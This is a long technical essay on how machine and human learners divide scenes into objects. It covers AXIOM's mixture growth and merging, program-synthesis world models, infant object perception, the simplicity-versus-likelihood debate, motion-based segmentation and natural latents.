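Suppose the model has one type, a red ball, whose redness follows a bell curve with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.05. An empty type would allow every redness from 0 to 1 equally, so $p_0(y) = 1$ and its logarithm is 0. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and natural logarithms, the threshold is $-2.30$. An object with a redness of 0.6 is two standard deviations from the mean and scores 0.08, so it joins the existing type. An object with a redness of 0.5 is four standard deviations away and scores $-5.92$, so it gets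 a new type. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the threshold is $-9.21$, and the second object would count as another red ball.

The term $\log\alpha$ is a simplicity penalty on each new component. At $\alpha = 0.1$, an empty component must make the observation more than ten times as probable as the best existing component does. At $\alpha = 0.0001$, the factor is 10,000. The detailed algorithm in *AXIOM* simplifies this rule to a fixed threshold for each mixture. The algorithm starts with the observation that the model explains worst and adds at most ten components at a time. *AXIOM* used the same settings for all ten of its games, whereas AdaSlot's penalty per slot needed a different value for each dataset.

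In Bayesian mixtures with slightly wrong templates, tiny misfits accumulate and the number of components grows without limit. AXIOM's rule also avoids this problem because it tests each observation separately, but a single extreme observation can create an unnecessary component. In the example with $\alpha = 0.1$, about 31 of every 10,000 observations of real red balls would fall below the threshold by chance. The excess would probably stay small, because the first such observation on each side of the mean would create a type to which similar ones would then be assigned. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the expected number of such observations per 10,000 is 0.02.

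### Bayesian model reduction

Growth alone would leave the model with a separate component for almost every unusual event. AXIOM therefore uses Bayesian model reduction, which Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, describe as a fast form of Bayesian model selection. It scores a simpler version of a fitted model from the fitted model's prior and posterior, without going back to the data. If $p(\theta)$ is the full model's prior, $p(\theta \mid x)$ its posterior and $\tilde p(\theta)$ the simpler model's prior, then

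$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{simpler model})}{p(x \mid \text{full model})} = \int p(\theta \mid x)\,\frac{\tilde p(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

In the earlier blue box example, the lid and body each have a brightness from 1 to 10. The two-object model initially assigns a 10% probability to the brightnesses being equal. If the camera then shows that both are exactly 7, this probability rises to 100%. The ratio of 100% to 10% is 10, so the one-object model is ten times as probable as the two-object model. Comparing the marginal likelihoods directly gives the same answer. If camera noise had left the probability at 60%, the ratio would have been 6.

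AXIOM uses a variant of this method. Every 500 frames, it samples up to 2,000 pairs of components from the interaction mixture and ranks them by how well each component in a pair explains the other. To test a merge, it adds the two components' accumulated statistics and subtracts one copy of the prior, which would otherwise count twice. It then generates data from its own model and checks how well the merged version predicts the reward and the next motion. AXIOM keeps the merge if the evidence lower bound, which measures fit minus a penalty for complexity, is at least as high as before, and otherwise undoes it. The paper's main text describes the same test as a decrease in expected free energy.

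Suppose the player has lost a point three times because a ball reached the bottom of the screen, once on the left, once in the middle and once on the right. Before merging, the model has three narrow events, none of which covers a ball that lands between those places. Merging replaces them with one wide event that covers the whole bottom edge. The model then has fewer components, and it predicts a lost point even in places where it has never seen a ball land.

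Model reduction merges only these kinds of event. It does not change the slots, types or motions, so if the first mixture has split a ball into two slots, this step won't rejoin them.

### Ten games, with and without merging

The researchers tested AXIOM on ten games they designed, each for 10,000 steps and with ten random seeds. They compared it with BBF, a neural network that learns to play without a world model, and DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model. They also tested AXIOM without merging and, separately, without the bonus its planner gives to informative actions. The table shows the average total reward.

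| Game | AXIOM | No merging | No information bonus | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −87 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −34 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −67 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 165 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 141 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 45 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 48 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
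| Impact | 189 | 197 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −45 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

Merging helped by far the most in Gold and Hunt, where the player can move freely in two dimensions. In Gold, the player collects coins in a field and avoids dogs. A model that has learned what happens when the player touches a coin in one corner can apply this elsewhere only if its components cover more than that corner. Merging also helped in Bounce, Drive and Fruits, but it lowered the scores in Cross and Jump.

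The paper says that AXIOM matched or beat both neural systems in every game, but its table shows AXIOM scoring below both in Cross and Drive. AXIOM's clearest advantage is learning speed. In Hunt, BBF scored about as well after 100,000 steps as AXIOM did after 10,000. AXIOM also has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

The benchmark suits AXIOM unusually well because every object is a sprite of a single colour, which is exactly what one of AXIOM's slots describes. The researchers chose this design to focus on motion and interactions rather than on dividing up images. So the scores are good evidence that AXIOM learns rules quickly once the objects are easy to find, but little evidence that it would find the objects in a photograph. A red ball with a white stripe, for example, would probably get two slots. The researchers also acknowledge that they built in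 AXIOM's basic assumptions about objects by hand, and they leave games such as those on Atari for future work.

### Why merging hurt exploration in Cross

In Cross, the player must cross eight lanes of traffic. Reaching the top earns a point, while hitting a car loses one and sends the player back to the bottom. AXIOM's average score was −68 with merging and −34 without it, although scores varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 36 and 25).

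The researchers attribute the difference to how merging interacts with the information bonus. The planner favours actions whose outcomes would change the model's beliefs, and a component that has covered few events is easier to change. A new, different outcome can shift a component's estimated probabilities by up to 50 percentage points if the component has covered one event, but by at most about 2 points if it has covered 50.

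Merging puts every upward step without a collision into one component, which soon covers many events. Moving up then seems uninformative everywhere, including near the top of the screen, where the player has never been. Collisions with cars of different colours still seem informative, so the agent seeks them out. Without merging, each position keeps its own component, so the agent heads for the unvisited top of the screen.

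The merged component correctly describes how the player moves, but it is harmful because it treats unvisited positions as already known, and the game's only reward is in one of them. The best score in Cross, −7, came from the version without the information bonus, which stopped trying to cross after the first few collisions, so the score doesn't indicate a better world model.

The researchers leave open when merging should start. Friston and colleagues suggest instead that the agent also value actions that would reveal which of several simpler models is right. They demonstrate this on a small task in which an agent looks at three coloured balls to discover a hidden rule. An agent in Cross could, in principle, test in the same way whether all upward steps are alike before merging them, but nobody has reported trying it there.

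### Changing the colours

The researchers also changed the games' appearance after 5,000 steps. When they replaced squares with circles and triangles, AXIOM still recognised the objects, presumably because it records only width and height as a measure of shape. When they changed the colours, it posited new types, although the objects behaved as before. Its scores often fell, then recovered as it relearned how each new type behaved.

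In the game Explode, the player moves a bucket to catch bombs that a bomber drops. AXIOM had learned one type for each of these three things, but after the colour change it made two different errors. It created new types for the bucket and the bomb, which split each of them into an old and a new version. It also assigned the bomber, now yellow, to the old bucket type, which merged two things that behave quite differently.

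Keeping the three types and recording that their colours had changed would have been a much shorter description. AXIOM couldn't find it because it assigns types from appearance alone, before it uses information about how the objects move or what they do. When the researchers set it to ignore colour, it identified all three objects in Explode correctly and its score didn't drop. This fix required a person to know what had changed, and it failed in Hunt and Fruits, where rewards and obstacles have the same shape.

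### Programs that name their objects

A program can define its kinds of object by what they do. EMPA, which Pedro Tsividis and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns a "theory" of each game, made up of classes of object and rules for what happens when members of two classes touch. It chooses among theories by Bayesian inference, so a prior takes the place of a penalty on length. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that systems of this kind write their models in restricted languages, and do well on benchmarks that the systems' creators designed together with the language. Such a language makes the right ontology easy to find, as AXIOM's single-colour sprites do, but the system can't model a game with a mechanism that the language can't express.

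WorldCoder (2024) uses ordinary Python instead. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes a function that returns the next state of the world, and rewrites it until its output is correct. Planning then only requires running the function. WorldCoder chooses its rules by how well they fit the recorded transitions, but it doesn't choose its objects, because the scene description it starts from already lists them.

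In tests by Piriyakulkij and colleagues on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of platforms and ladders, WorldCoder's program was less than 100 lines long. It let the player fly around the map and fire bullets, which don't exist in the game. PoE-World's collection of small programs was more than 4,000 lines long, but it didn't invent bullets, and it correctly represented how platforms and ladders restrict movement. A likely reason is that PoE-World can remove one bad rule by lowering its weight, whereas WorldCoder has to repair the whole program.

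PoE-World also has limits. It correctly predicted the whole next observation in 31% of random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, compared with WorldCoder's 10%, and its planner succeeded in five of nine attempts. It avoids hidden variables by letting every small program read the entire history, so a rule about a ball behind a box would have to infer the ball's position from earlier frames each time. Adding a hidden variable, such as how long the player has been falling, would change the input to every program, and all of them might need revision.

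Later systems have returned to single programs, with mixed results. *Mind-Studio* (2026) generates one program that updates the objects and draws the scene, and it scores 48.7% on one of its measures, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. However, *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter language model fails to write a whole world as one program once more than about eight rules interact, so the correct program may be too hard to find even if it is short.

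*VisualPatchWorld* (2026) deals with this by having a language model write several programs with different mechanisms, fitting the constants in each, and keeping the one that best predicts data held back from fitting. According to the paper, if the chosen program is wrong, none of the candidates had the right mechanism. Astronomers were in the same position in 1859, when no one had yet proposed the theory that would explain Mercury's orbit without the planet Vulcan.

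### Penalising length, or asking for simplicity

Neither WorldCoder nor PoE-World explicitly penalises the length of its program. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) does, choosing the number of steps $k$ that minimises

$$\lambda^k \times \text{reconstruction error}, \qquad \lambda > 1.$$

With $\lambda = 1.1$, each further step must reduce the error by more than about 9%. According to the paper, a fixed number of steps would break simple events into needlessly small pieces, much as too many slots break up simple objects. The penalty applies to steps, though, so it reduces the number of objects only if describing an object takes extra steps.

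One can also ask a language model to simplify its program. Rodionov (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must discover each game's rules and goal by playing. After each stage of play, Rodionov prompted the agent to remove distinctions that the evidence didn't require and to replace special cases with shared rules.

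The prompts raised the average score by 3 to 8 points out of 100 in three of four settings. In the fourth, which combined the weaker language model with the lower reasoning effort, the score fell by 3 points. Rodionov had warned that simplifying too early could damage a partly correct model. Such damage would fit this result and resembles what happened to AXIOM in Cross. But each agent played each game only once per setting, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

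The language model mattered more than the prompts. An agent using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort completed every public level when it was required only to keep a written description of the game, not to write a program or simplify.

### Adding a distinction when behaviour is inconsistent

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) presents a successor to WorldCoder that starts from pixels and can revise its own list of types. It keeps a table of what happened each time it performed an action on a type of object in a given context. In a game without chance, the same combination of action, type and context should always have the same effect, so if the effect varies, the model is missing a distinction.

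Suppose that pressing a button opens a door in 6 of 12 attempts. The outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If all six successes came from red buttons and all six failures from blue ones, distinguishing buttons by colour reduces the entropy to 0. OPINE-World looks for such distinctions where the most entropy remains unexplained. This rule has an advantage over AXIOM's types because it doesn't call for a new distinction when a change of colour doesn't affect behaviour.

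The system also uses the table to explore, by trying actions whose effects are still uncertain. With the language model Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4 on the ARC-AGI-3 games and completed 20 of the 25. Without the table, it scored 58.2 and completed 12. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system discovered 920 effects and the reduced one discovered 449. The reduced system's programs correctly included 96% of the effects it had seen, so it failed mainly because it tried too few things.

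Organising a program around object types too early can make it less accurate and harder to correct. Courtis and colleagues compared several ways of structuring the code for one demanding game. The programs were least accurate on new transitions when the rules for each type of object had to be in that type's own class. Many effects involved several objects at once, so they didn't belong naturally to any one type. Some of these programs were also built around wrong types chosen while the evidence was still unclear, and correcting them later required extensive rewriting. The most accurate programs kept a separate record for each object but handled interactions in shared code.

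## Do people carve the world by simplicity?

People simplify what they see, but they don't always choose the objects that give the shortest description of a scene. Infants of three or four months group surfaces by their motion and by visible gaps, and ignore the similarities of colour and shape that adults also use. Adults may treat a car as one object or pick out its wheels, and the picture doesn't determine which is right. Researchers usually score models against the objects that people recognise, so those human judgements need as much scrutiny as the models.

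### What a four-month-old treats as one object

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that infants find objects using a few principles about how material things move. Her *Principles of Object Perception* (1990) defines the first two in terms of connected surface points, which are adjacent in both the visual field and depth and stay adjacent when they move.

| Principle | What it means | Example |
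|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Two points are on the same object only if a path of connected points links them | A ball that rolls away from a box is not part of the box |
| Boundedness | Two points are on different objects only if no such path links them | A lid that always moves with its box is part of the box |
| Rigidity | Surfaces that move differently are on different objects, unless a flexible part visibly joins them | Two blocks that slide past each other are two objects |
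| No action at a distance | Surfaces that move together are connected, unless there is a visible gap | Two ends of a stick that move together behind a box are one stick |

Spelke (1994) states two further principles. Continuity means that a moving object traces exactly one connected path through space and time. Contact, which includes the ban on action at a distance, means that objects move together if and only if they touch.

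The best-known evidence comes from Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*. They repeatedly showed four-month-olds a rod with its middle hidden behind a block until the infants' looking time had fallen by half. Then they took the block away and showed either a complete rod or two pieces with a gap between them. Infants usually look longer at things that seem new, so looking longer at the broken rod suggests that they had taken the partly hidden rod to be whole. The table gives the average increase in looking time, with 16 infants in each row.

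| What the infants saw first | Complete rod, extra seconds | Broken rod, extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moving as a unit behind the block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Top of the rod moving, bottom still | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Still rod behind the block | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Still rod in front of the block | −0.1 | 8.9 |

The large difference in the first row came from the first time the infants saw each test rod, and there was no reliable difference on the second showing. Still, the contrast with the third row is striking, because an adult would see the still rod, with its aligned edges and single colour, as one rod. The infants could tell the two test rods apart, as the last row shows. In a further experiment they reacted when the gap was wider than the block, so they had noticed the visible ends. But they apparently had no definite view of what was behind the block, so infants looking at a still scene may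 not settle on either one object or two.

In other experiments that Spelke reviews, infants also relied on motion more than appearance. They treated a moving, partly hidden object as connected just as strongly when its visible parts differed in colour and texture and made an irregular shape. Three-month-olds treated two still, touching objects as one even when the objects had different colours, textures and shapes. Leclerc's code for images would put a boundary between two such objects if the contrast was strong enough. Infants can detect symmetry and aligned edges in some of these displays, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the result.

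Infants use a rod's motion in the room, rather than the motion of its image, to judge whether the rod is connected. In one experiment, infants sat in a chair that swung back and forth. When the rod stood still, its image slid across their visual field, but they didn't treat the rod as connected. When the rod moved in step with the chair, which cancelled the motion of its image, they did. A video model that groups pixels by their motion within the frame would get both cases wrong unless it first corrected for the camera's movement.

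Infants also count objects over time. Spelke and colleagues had an object pass behind two screens in turn. Four-month-olds later treated the event as involving one object if it had appeared in the gap between the screens, and two if something had vanished behind the first screen and come out from behind the second without crossing the gap. A slot network that gives the ball a new slot after it passes the box wrongly represents one continuously moving object as two.

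Infants start to use matching colours and aligned edges to join the parts of a still object between five and seven months. They start to use mismatched colours and edges to separate objects later, at some point before 30 months. This delay counts against the view of the early twentieth-century Gestalt psychologists that perception always tends toward the simplest and most regular organisation, because a single tendency should produce all its effects at about the same age. Spelke suggests that children may learn many separate rules about particular kinds of display.

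### Simplicity in how things move

A simplicity penalty on motion can still produce the infants' answers. Kemp and Xu, in *An ideal observer model of infant object perception*, worked out what a perfect Bayesian reasoner would conclude about a small block resting on a larger one. Three-month-olds seem to see one object when both blocks are still. Infants also seem to see one when the blocks move in the same direction, and two when they move in opposite directions.

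Kemp and Xu's first model assumes only that matter persists, moves continuously and can't overlap, that each object stays in one piece, and that objects move independently. All motions that satisfy these rules are equally probable. In their calculation, an object had 5 possible shapes, 900 starting places and 10 paths. One object can therefore appear in 45,000 ways and two objects in about two billion, so any particular two-object interpretation gets a far smaller share of the probability. Bayesian model selection applies this penalty automatically, and as a result the model infers one object in all three scenes, including the one in which the blocks move apart.

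The second model makes smooth motion more probable. For a single object,

$$p(\text{motion}) \propto \exp\left(-\lambda_{\text{space}}\int R_{\text{space}}\,dt \;-\; \lambda_{\text{time}}\int R_{\text{time}}\,dt\right).$$

$R_{\text{space}}$ is large when neighbouring points of the object have different velocities, and $R_{\text{time}}$ is large when its points speed up, slow down or turn. If the two blocks sliding in opposite directions are one object, the points along their border have very different velocities, so this motion has a tiny probability. If they are two objects, each moves rigidly and the border adds nothing to $R_{\text{space}}$. This difference in probability outweighs the automatic penalty, so the second model gives two objects for this scene and still gives one for the others, as infants do.

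A low probability corresponds to a long code, so the smoothness prior is also a simplicity penalty. Irregular motion adds bits, much as it did in the code for the lid and the body of the box. The penalty on extra objects merges the blocks, while the penalty on irregular motion separates them. However, Kemp and Xu chose the two weights themselves (10,000 for space and 250 for time) and assumed that the infant already knew every velocity. They also left out colour and texture, which is more reasonable in a model of three-month-olds than in a model of adults.

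A graded penalty also handles cases that a strict rule can't. Infants can follow things that change shape, such as moving animals, so they can't assume that every object is rigid. Kemp and Xu argue that young infants also expect steady motion, an expectation Spelke had thought developed later. In one experiment, 3.5-month-olds were surprised when a toy car came out from behind a screen despite an obstacle in its path. But four- and six-month-olds failed a more direct test of the same expectation. Kemp and Xu proposed a stronger test, with a much more crooked path.

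### The simplest interpretation or the likeliest?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether adults see the simplest interpretation of a picture or the one most likely to be true. The simplicity view began with the Gestalt psychologists, and Froyen, Feldman and Singh (2015) credit Hochberg and McAlister in 1953 and Attneave in 1954 with first using information theory to measure simplicity. The likelihood view goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz. Froyen and colleagues' own model, Bayesian hierarchical grouping, treats the dots or edges in an image as the output of a mixture of objects, and infers how many objects there are and which one produced each element.

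A code can predict how many objects people see. Van der Helm's *Simplicity in perceptual organization* illustrates this with four figures, each made from two line segments. Describing a figure as one object takes a number for each segment and angle, while describing it as two objects always takes two numbers for the segments, plus one for each coincidence in how they are placed.

| Position of the two segments | One object | Two objects | What people see |
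|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Two |
| An end of one touches the middle of the other (a T) | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Two |
| They meet end to end at an angle (a hook) | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | One |
| They meet end to end in a straight line | 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | One |

In every row, people see the interpretation with the smaller total. The results for the T and the hook come from an experiment by the psychologist Jacob Feldman, who used twelve figures of this kind. Likelihood can also explain much of the pattern, since two separate sticks rarely land end to end by chance. Through the 1980s and 1990s, supporters of each view kept finding examples like this, and the other side could usually explain them.

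In 1996 Nick Chater argued that the two principles are equivalent. His argument relies on the same link between code lengths and probabilities as a two-part code. If each extra bit halves the probability, the interpretation with the shortest total description is also the most probable. The conversion also works in the other direction, because any set of probabilities defines a code. Feldman (2004), in *Bayes and the Simplicity Principle in Perception*, describes the result more cautiously, as showing that the two principles' decisions "tend to agree asymptotically". Thornton (2014), in *Infotropism as the underlying principle of perceptual organization*, describes the equivalence as "now widely assumed".

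Van der Helm (2020) calls the claim "simply untrue". Helmholtz's principle is about how often things occur in the world, but the probabilities in the conversion come from the code, and nothing guarantees that they match those frequencies. If a straight edge takes 5 fewer bits to describe than a curved one, the corresponding prior treats straight edges as 32 times as common. Van der Helm sees no reason to assume that they are more common at all.

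The objection is logically sound. Chater's conversion holds for any code, so it can't show that the visual system's code is accurate.

 

How much the mismatch matters depends on the world. A theorem about program length shows that, for typical things, the gap between the code length and the length that the true frequencies would give is at most about the number of bits needed to state those frequencies. Van der Helm argues that shapes are so varied that this limit is loose, and a simplicity-based prior for shapes may be badly wrong. The limit is much tighter for the bits that describe the picture once the interpretation is known, because objects can be arranged in only a few basically different ways relative to a viewer.

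A moving viewer can therefore recover from a bad prior. Suppose the prior favors a false interpretation by 10 bits, a factor of about 1,000, and each new view is 16 times as probable under the true interpretation as under the false one. Each view then provides 4 bits of evidence, so three views are enough to overturn the prior. A model that gets a single photograph can't correct its prior this way.

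The choice of code matters here for the same reason the choice of programming language mattered for Solomonoff's prior. Van der Helm cites evidence that visual patterns rank in much the same order under different codes, but grants that this isn't solid proof. Chater's conversion leaves the empirical question open. Answering it would require measuring both the code people use and the frequencies in their surroundings.

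### Can a general learner find these principles?

The experiments with rods don't show that the principles are innate, because four-month-olds have had four months to watch things move. Fränken, Lucas and colleagues, in *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, tested whether a general-purpose learner could learn them. Their system turns each frame of a short clip into a grid of discrete codes and makes a mask for each code. It then searches for short programs that predict how the masks change. The programs are built from simple functions that do arithmetic, combine masks and move them.

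The system received ten images from each of eight small worlds based on infant experiments. According to Fränken and colleagues, it found programs that capture rigidity and the persistence of hidden objects. It also described a block that breaks the usual rules by melting.

The result is weaker evidence against built-in knowledge than it seems, because one of the basic functions shifts a whole mask sideways, which makes rigid motion among the shortest things the language can express. The masks also come from the image codes, before the system processes motion, whereas young infants rely on motion and largely ignore colour. The experiment shows that ten images can be enough when the language already makes the right regularities short. V-JEPA 2 had far more video but no such language, and in Xie and Alanwar's tests its predictions mostly failed to track a hidden ball.

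### Where people depart from the shortest code

Ten patches of a scene can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Van der Helm estimates that people organise a scene in 100 to 300 milliseconds, so the visual system can't test every grouping one at a time.

*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) goes further and argues that formal simplicity is generally unrelated to what people find easy. For example, people notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than they notice that it contains the same shape twice, even though a symmetrical figure takes an extra operation to produce, because the copied shape has to be flipped as well as moved.

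The same rule can also be easy to learn in one setting and hard in another. Seven-month-olds pick up the repetition in made-up words such as "dubaba" and recognise it in new syllables. Adults fail to learn the same pattern in parts of speech, such as noun-noun-verb, although they can tell nouns from verbs. Animals readily link a taste with sickness and a sound with pain, but find it difficult or impossible to link a taste with pain or a sound with sickness.

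One visual illusion suggests that people sometimes rely on frequency rather than simplicity. A line that ends in arrow tails looks longer than an equal line that ends in arrowheads. The simplest inference would be that the lines are equal, but in natural scenes, lines with tails tend to be longer.

Most of these examples concern rules and lengths, and none of them directly tests how many objects people see. A defender of simplicity could also reply that people use different codes for tastes, syllables and shapes. Endress would accept part of that reply, since he thinks a useful measure of complexity has to start from the operations people actually have. But then researchers have to discover those operations by experiment before simplicity can predict anything.

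### Trees, leaves and wheels

Even a complete account of motion would not settle how finely people divide a scene into objects. Spelke gives the example of a horse and its rider, who touch and move together. Under her principles, they count as one object, but adults see two. She concludes that people also need a process that recognises particular kinds of thing. The principles still help by ruling out absurd combinations, such as the rider's head and a tree behind it.

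How people divide things into objects depends on what they are doing. When someone pushes a car down the street, the wheels move with the body, but a mechanic who jacks it up can spin one wheel on its own. Someone carrying a potted tree treats it as one object, while someone raking up its leaves treats it as many. A single fixed penalty per object can't produce both divisions.

Researchers' standard datasets differ in this way. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, compare three conventions. Segment Anything, a widely used segmentation model trained on labelled images, often marks the logo on a bottle, a shadow or a camera lens as a separate segment. The EntitySeg dataset is closer to whole objects, but also marks walls and streets. Venkatesh and colleagues keep only the things that would move as a unit when pushed.

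People also did not fully agree with one another about how to segment the Berkeley photographs that Mobahi and colleagues used. Some of the disagreement may come from people choosing different levels of detail. Suppose one person outlines a car of 1,000 pixels, and another also outlines its wheels, which cover 200 of them. The two disagree about whether the pixels belong together in 160,000 pairs, or 32% of the pairs inside the car, although the second person drew every boundary that the first did. A score based on such pairs counts a finer division as a mistake, whether a person or a model made it.

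### Finding objects by what moves together

Several research groups have applied Spelke's idea to machine vision. They define a Spelke object as a collection of physical stuff that moves together under everyday forces, regardless of its category.

*Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (2022) trains a network called EISEN to predict whether pairs of points in a still image would move together. Most objects move only when something else moves them, so in videos of a robot arm, the arm and the object it holds move together. EISEN learns to separate their motions during training. Klepach and colleagues' slot network, which put an arm and a ball in one slot, did not have this step.

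*Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) extracts objects from a model trained to predict video. The method copies one small patch of an image to a new place and has the model fill in the rest of the next frame. If the patch came from a cup, the whole cup usually moves with it, even though the training used no object labels. The paper also measures how strongly two points belong together by how often they would move together across many scenes.

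Under this measure, whether a leaf is part of a tree depends on how often the two move together, which is a fact about the world, and on a cut-off that someone has to choose. Suppose a leaf and the trunk move together in 30% of scenes, a wheel and the car's roof in 80%, and a door and the roof in 98%. With a cut-off of 50%, the car is one object and the leaf is separate from the tree. A cut-off of 90% also separates the wheel from the car, while a cut-off of 20% makes the leaf part of the tree.

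Venkatesh and colleagues point out that a copied patch doesn't show how the object would look in its new place, where the light may differ. They add that the earlier model makes a single prediction, so it produces a blurred average when a person in the picture could move in several ways. Their own model, SpelkeNet, learns from internet videos to predict a range of possible motions for each part of an image.

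To find an object, SpelkeNet first estimates which regions are likely to move. It then applies a "virtual poke", which specifies a motion at one point, and predicts how everything else would move in response. After repeating this with pokes in different directions, it groups the pixels that move with the poked point. The method finds one object per poked location, so nobody has to set the number of slots in advance.

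Venkatesh and colleagues also built a test set, SpelkeBench. They started from EntitySeg's labels and removed background, such as sky and ground, and things people can't ordinarily move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. They chose 500 varied images from what remained and hand-labelled another 50 images of robots at work. SpelkeNet matched these labels better than SAM, even though only SAM had learned from human labels. SpelkeNet's segments also gave more realistic results when image-editing programs used them to move objects in photographs.

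Part of SpelkeNet's lead over SAM comes from how SpelkeBench defines an object, since a logo that SAM marks correctly by its own convention counts as an error there. Nobody pushed the objects in the photographs, so the labels also depend on people's judgements about what would move. The definition leaves out many things that people call objects, such as a kitchen sink, and a model that treated the sink as part of the wall would not score any lower on the benchmark.

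## Would two learners of the same world posit the same objects?

Two learners can predict a scene equally well, describe it in equally few bits and still posit different objects. Researchers have proved that learners must agree only in special cases, mainly when several parts of the scene each reveal the same hidden variable.

To make the question precise, let $X$ be everything that both learners observe. Learner A explains $X$ with latent variables $\Lambda_A$, learner B explains it with $\Lambda_B$, and both give every possible $X$ the same probability. If someone who knew only B's latents could work out A's, then A's latents translate into B's terms. If the translation also works in the other direction, the learners have the same latents under different labels. The identifiability proofs for slot networks cover learners with slots of the right number and size, but this definition also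 applies when one learner is a program and the other is a person.

### Equally short descriptions

Suppose two learners see scenes in which a ball and a box are each red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. Learner A stores both colours, while Learner B stores the ball's colour and whether the box matches it. Both use two bits per scene and can redraw every scene, so the length of the encoded data gives no reason to prefer a variable for the box's colour to one for "matching". The two decoding programs may differ by a few bits, but which one is shorter can depend on the programming language.

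Good compression can even require mixing objects together. Suppose balls come in three equally common colours. Storing each ball's colour separately takes 2 bits, or 10 bits for five balls. But five balls have only 243 possible colour combinations, so 8 bits are enough to number them all, and none of those 8 bits belongs to a particular ball. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) makes a similar point about Solomonoff's shortest programs. Nothing in the mathematics stops the shortest program for some data from being unintelligible, although people tend to picture it as an elegant theory.

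Learners can also differ because of noise. Factor analysis is a statistical model in which a few hidden factors, plus independent noise, produce many measurements. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, points out that the factors' values are not uniquely determined even when the number of factors is known and the factors cannot be rotated into another set.

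A small case shows why. Let the hidden factor be a surface's brightness, with variance 1, and let each of $k$ pixels report that brightness plus noise of variance 1. The best estimate from the pixels captures $k/(k+1)$ of the factor's variance, and the remaining $1/(k+1)$ has nothing to do with any pixel. If the distributions are bell curves, a second learner can keep the estimate and reverse the sign of the remainder, and its factor will fit the pixels exactly as well. The correlation between the two learners' factors is

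$$\frac{k}{k+1} - \frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{k-1}{k+1}.$$

The correlation is 0 with one pixel, 0.8 with nine, and 0.98 with 99. The learners have to agree more closely as more pixels independently measure the same thing.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a general theorem. They divide the observations into parts, such as two patches of the ball, and set two conditions for a latent $\Lambda$. Mediation means that the parts are independent of one another once we know $\Lambda$. Redundancy means that any one part is enough to work out $\Lambda$. For two parts,

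$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$ is the number of bits one part reveals about the other when we already know $\Lambda$. $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify $\Lambda$ to someone who has already seen $X_1$. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in any region, and the molecules in distant regions have almost nothing else in common.

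The rolling ball's velocity is a natural latent over two of its patches if nothing else connects them. If one patch is on the white stripe and the other is on the red part, neither reveals the other's colour, but both reveal the velocity. A patch of the ball and a patch of the box move independently and share no information, so the only natural latent over them is a constant. The conditions therefore group the stripe with the rest of the ball and exclude the box.

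The main theorem says that if A's latent is natural and B's latent mediates between the same parts, then A's latent is a function of B's. The reason is short. Once we know B's latent, the two parts are independent. But each part reveals A's latent, so if A's latent could still vary, the parts would vary together. It therefore can't vary, which means that B's latent already fixes it. When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem becomes

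$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the number of bits of connection that B's latent leaves unexplained, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most that either part leaves unknown about A's latent.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Learner B can use the patch $X_1$ itself as its latent, since a copy of $X_1$ explains everything the two patches share. A's latent must then be a function of $X_1$ alone and, by the same argument, of $X_2$ alone. The proof of the converse assumes that A's latent, like B's, mediates. A comment on the forum version of *Natural Latents* points out that this assumption is necessary because otherwise A could meet the guarantee with a latent that never varies.

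### A coin in two batches

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. Suppose learner A's latent is the majority result from the first 1,000 flips and learner B's latent is the bias.

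The batches are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is 0. The opening batch determines its own majority exactly. The later batch nearly always has the same majority, and disagrees only when the bias is close to one half, so it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most $2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is loose. The later batch's 0.058 bits would fall slowly with batch size, from about 0.18 for batches of 100 flips to 0.018 for batches of 10,000.

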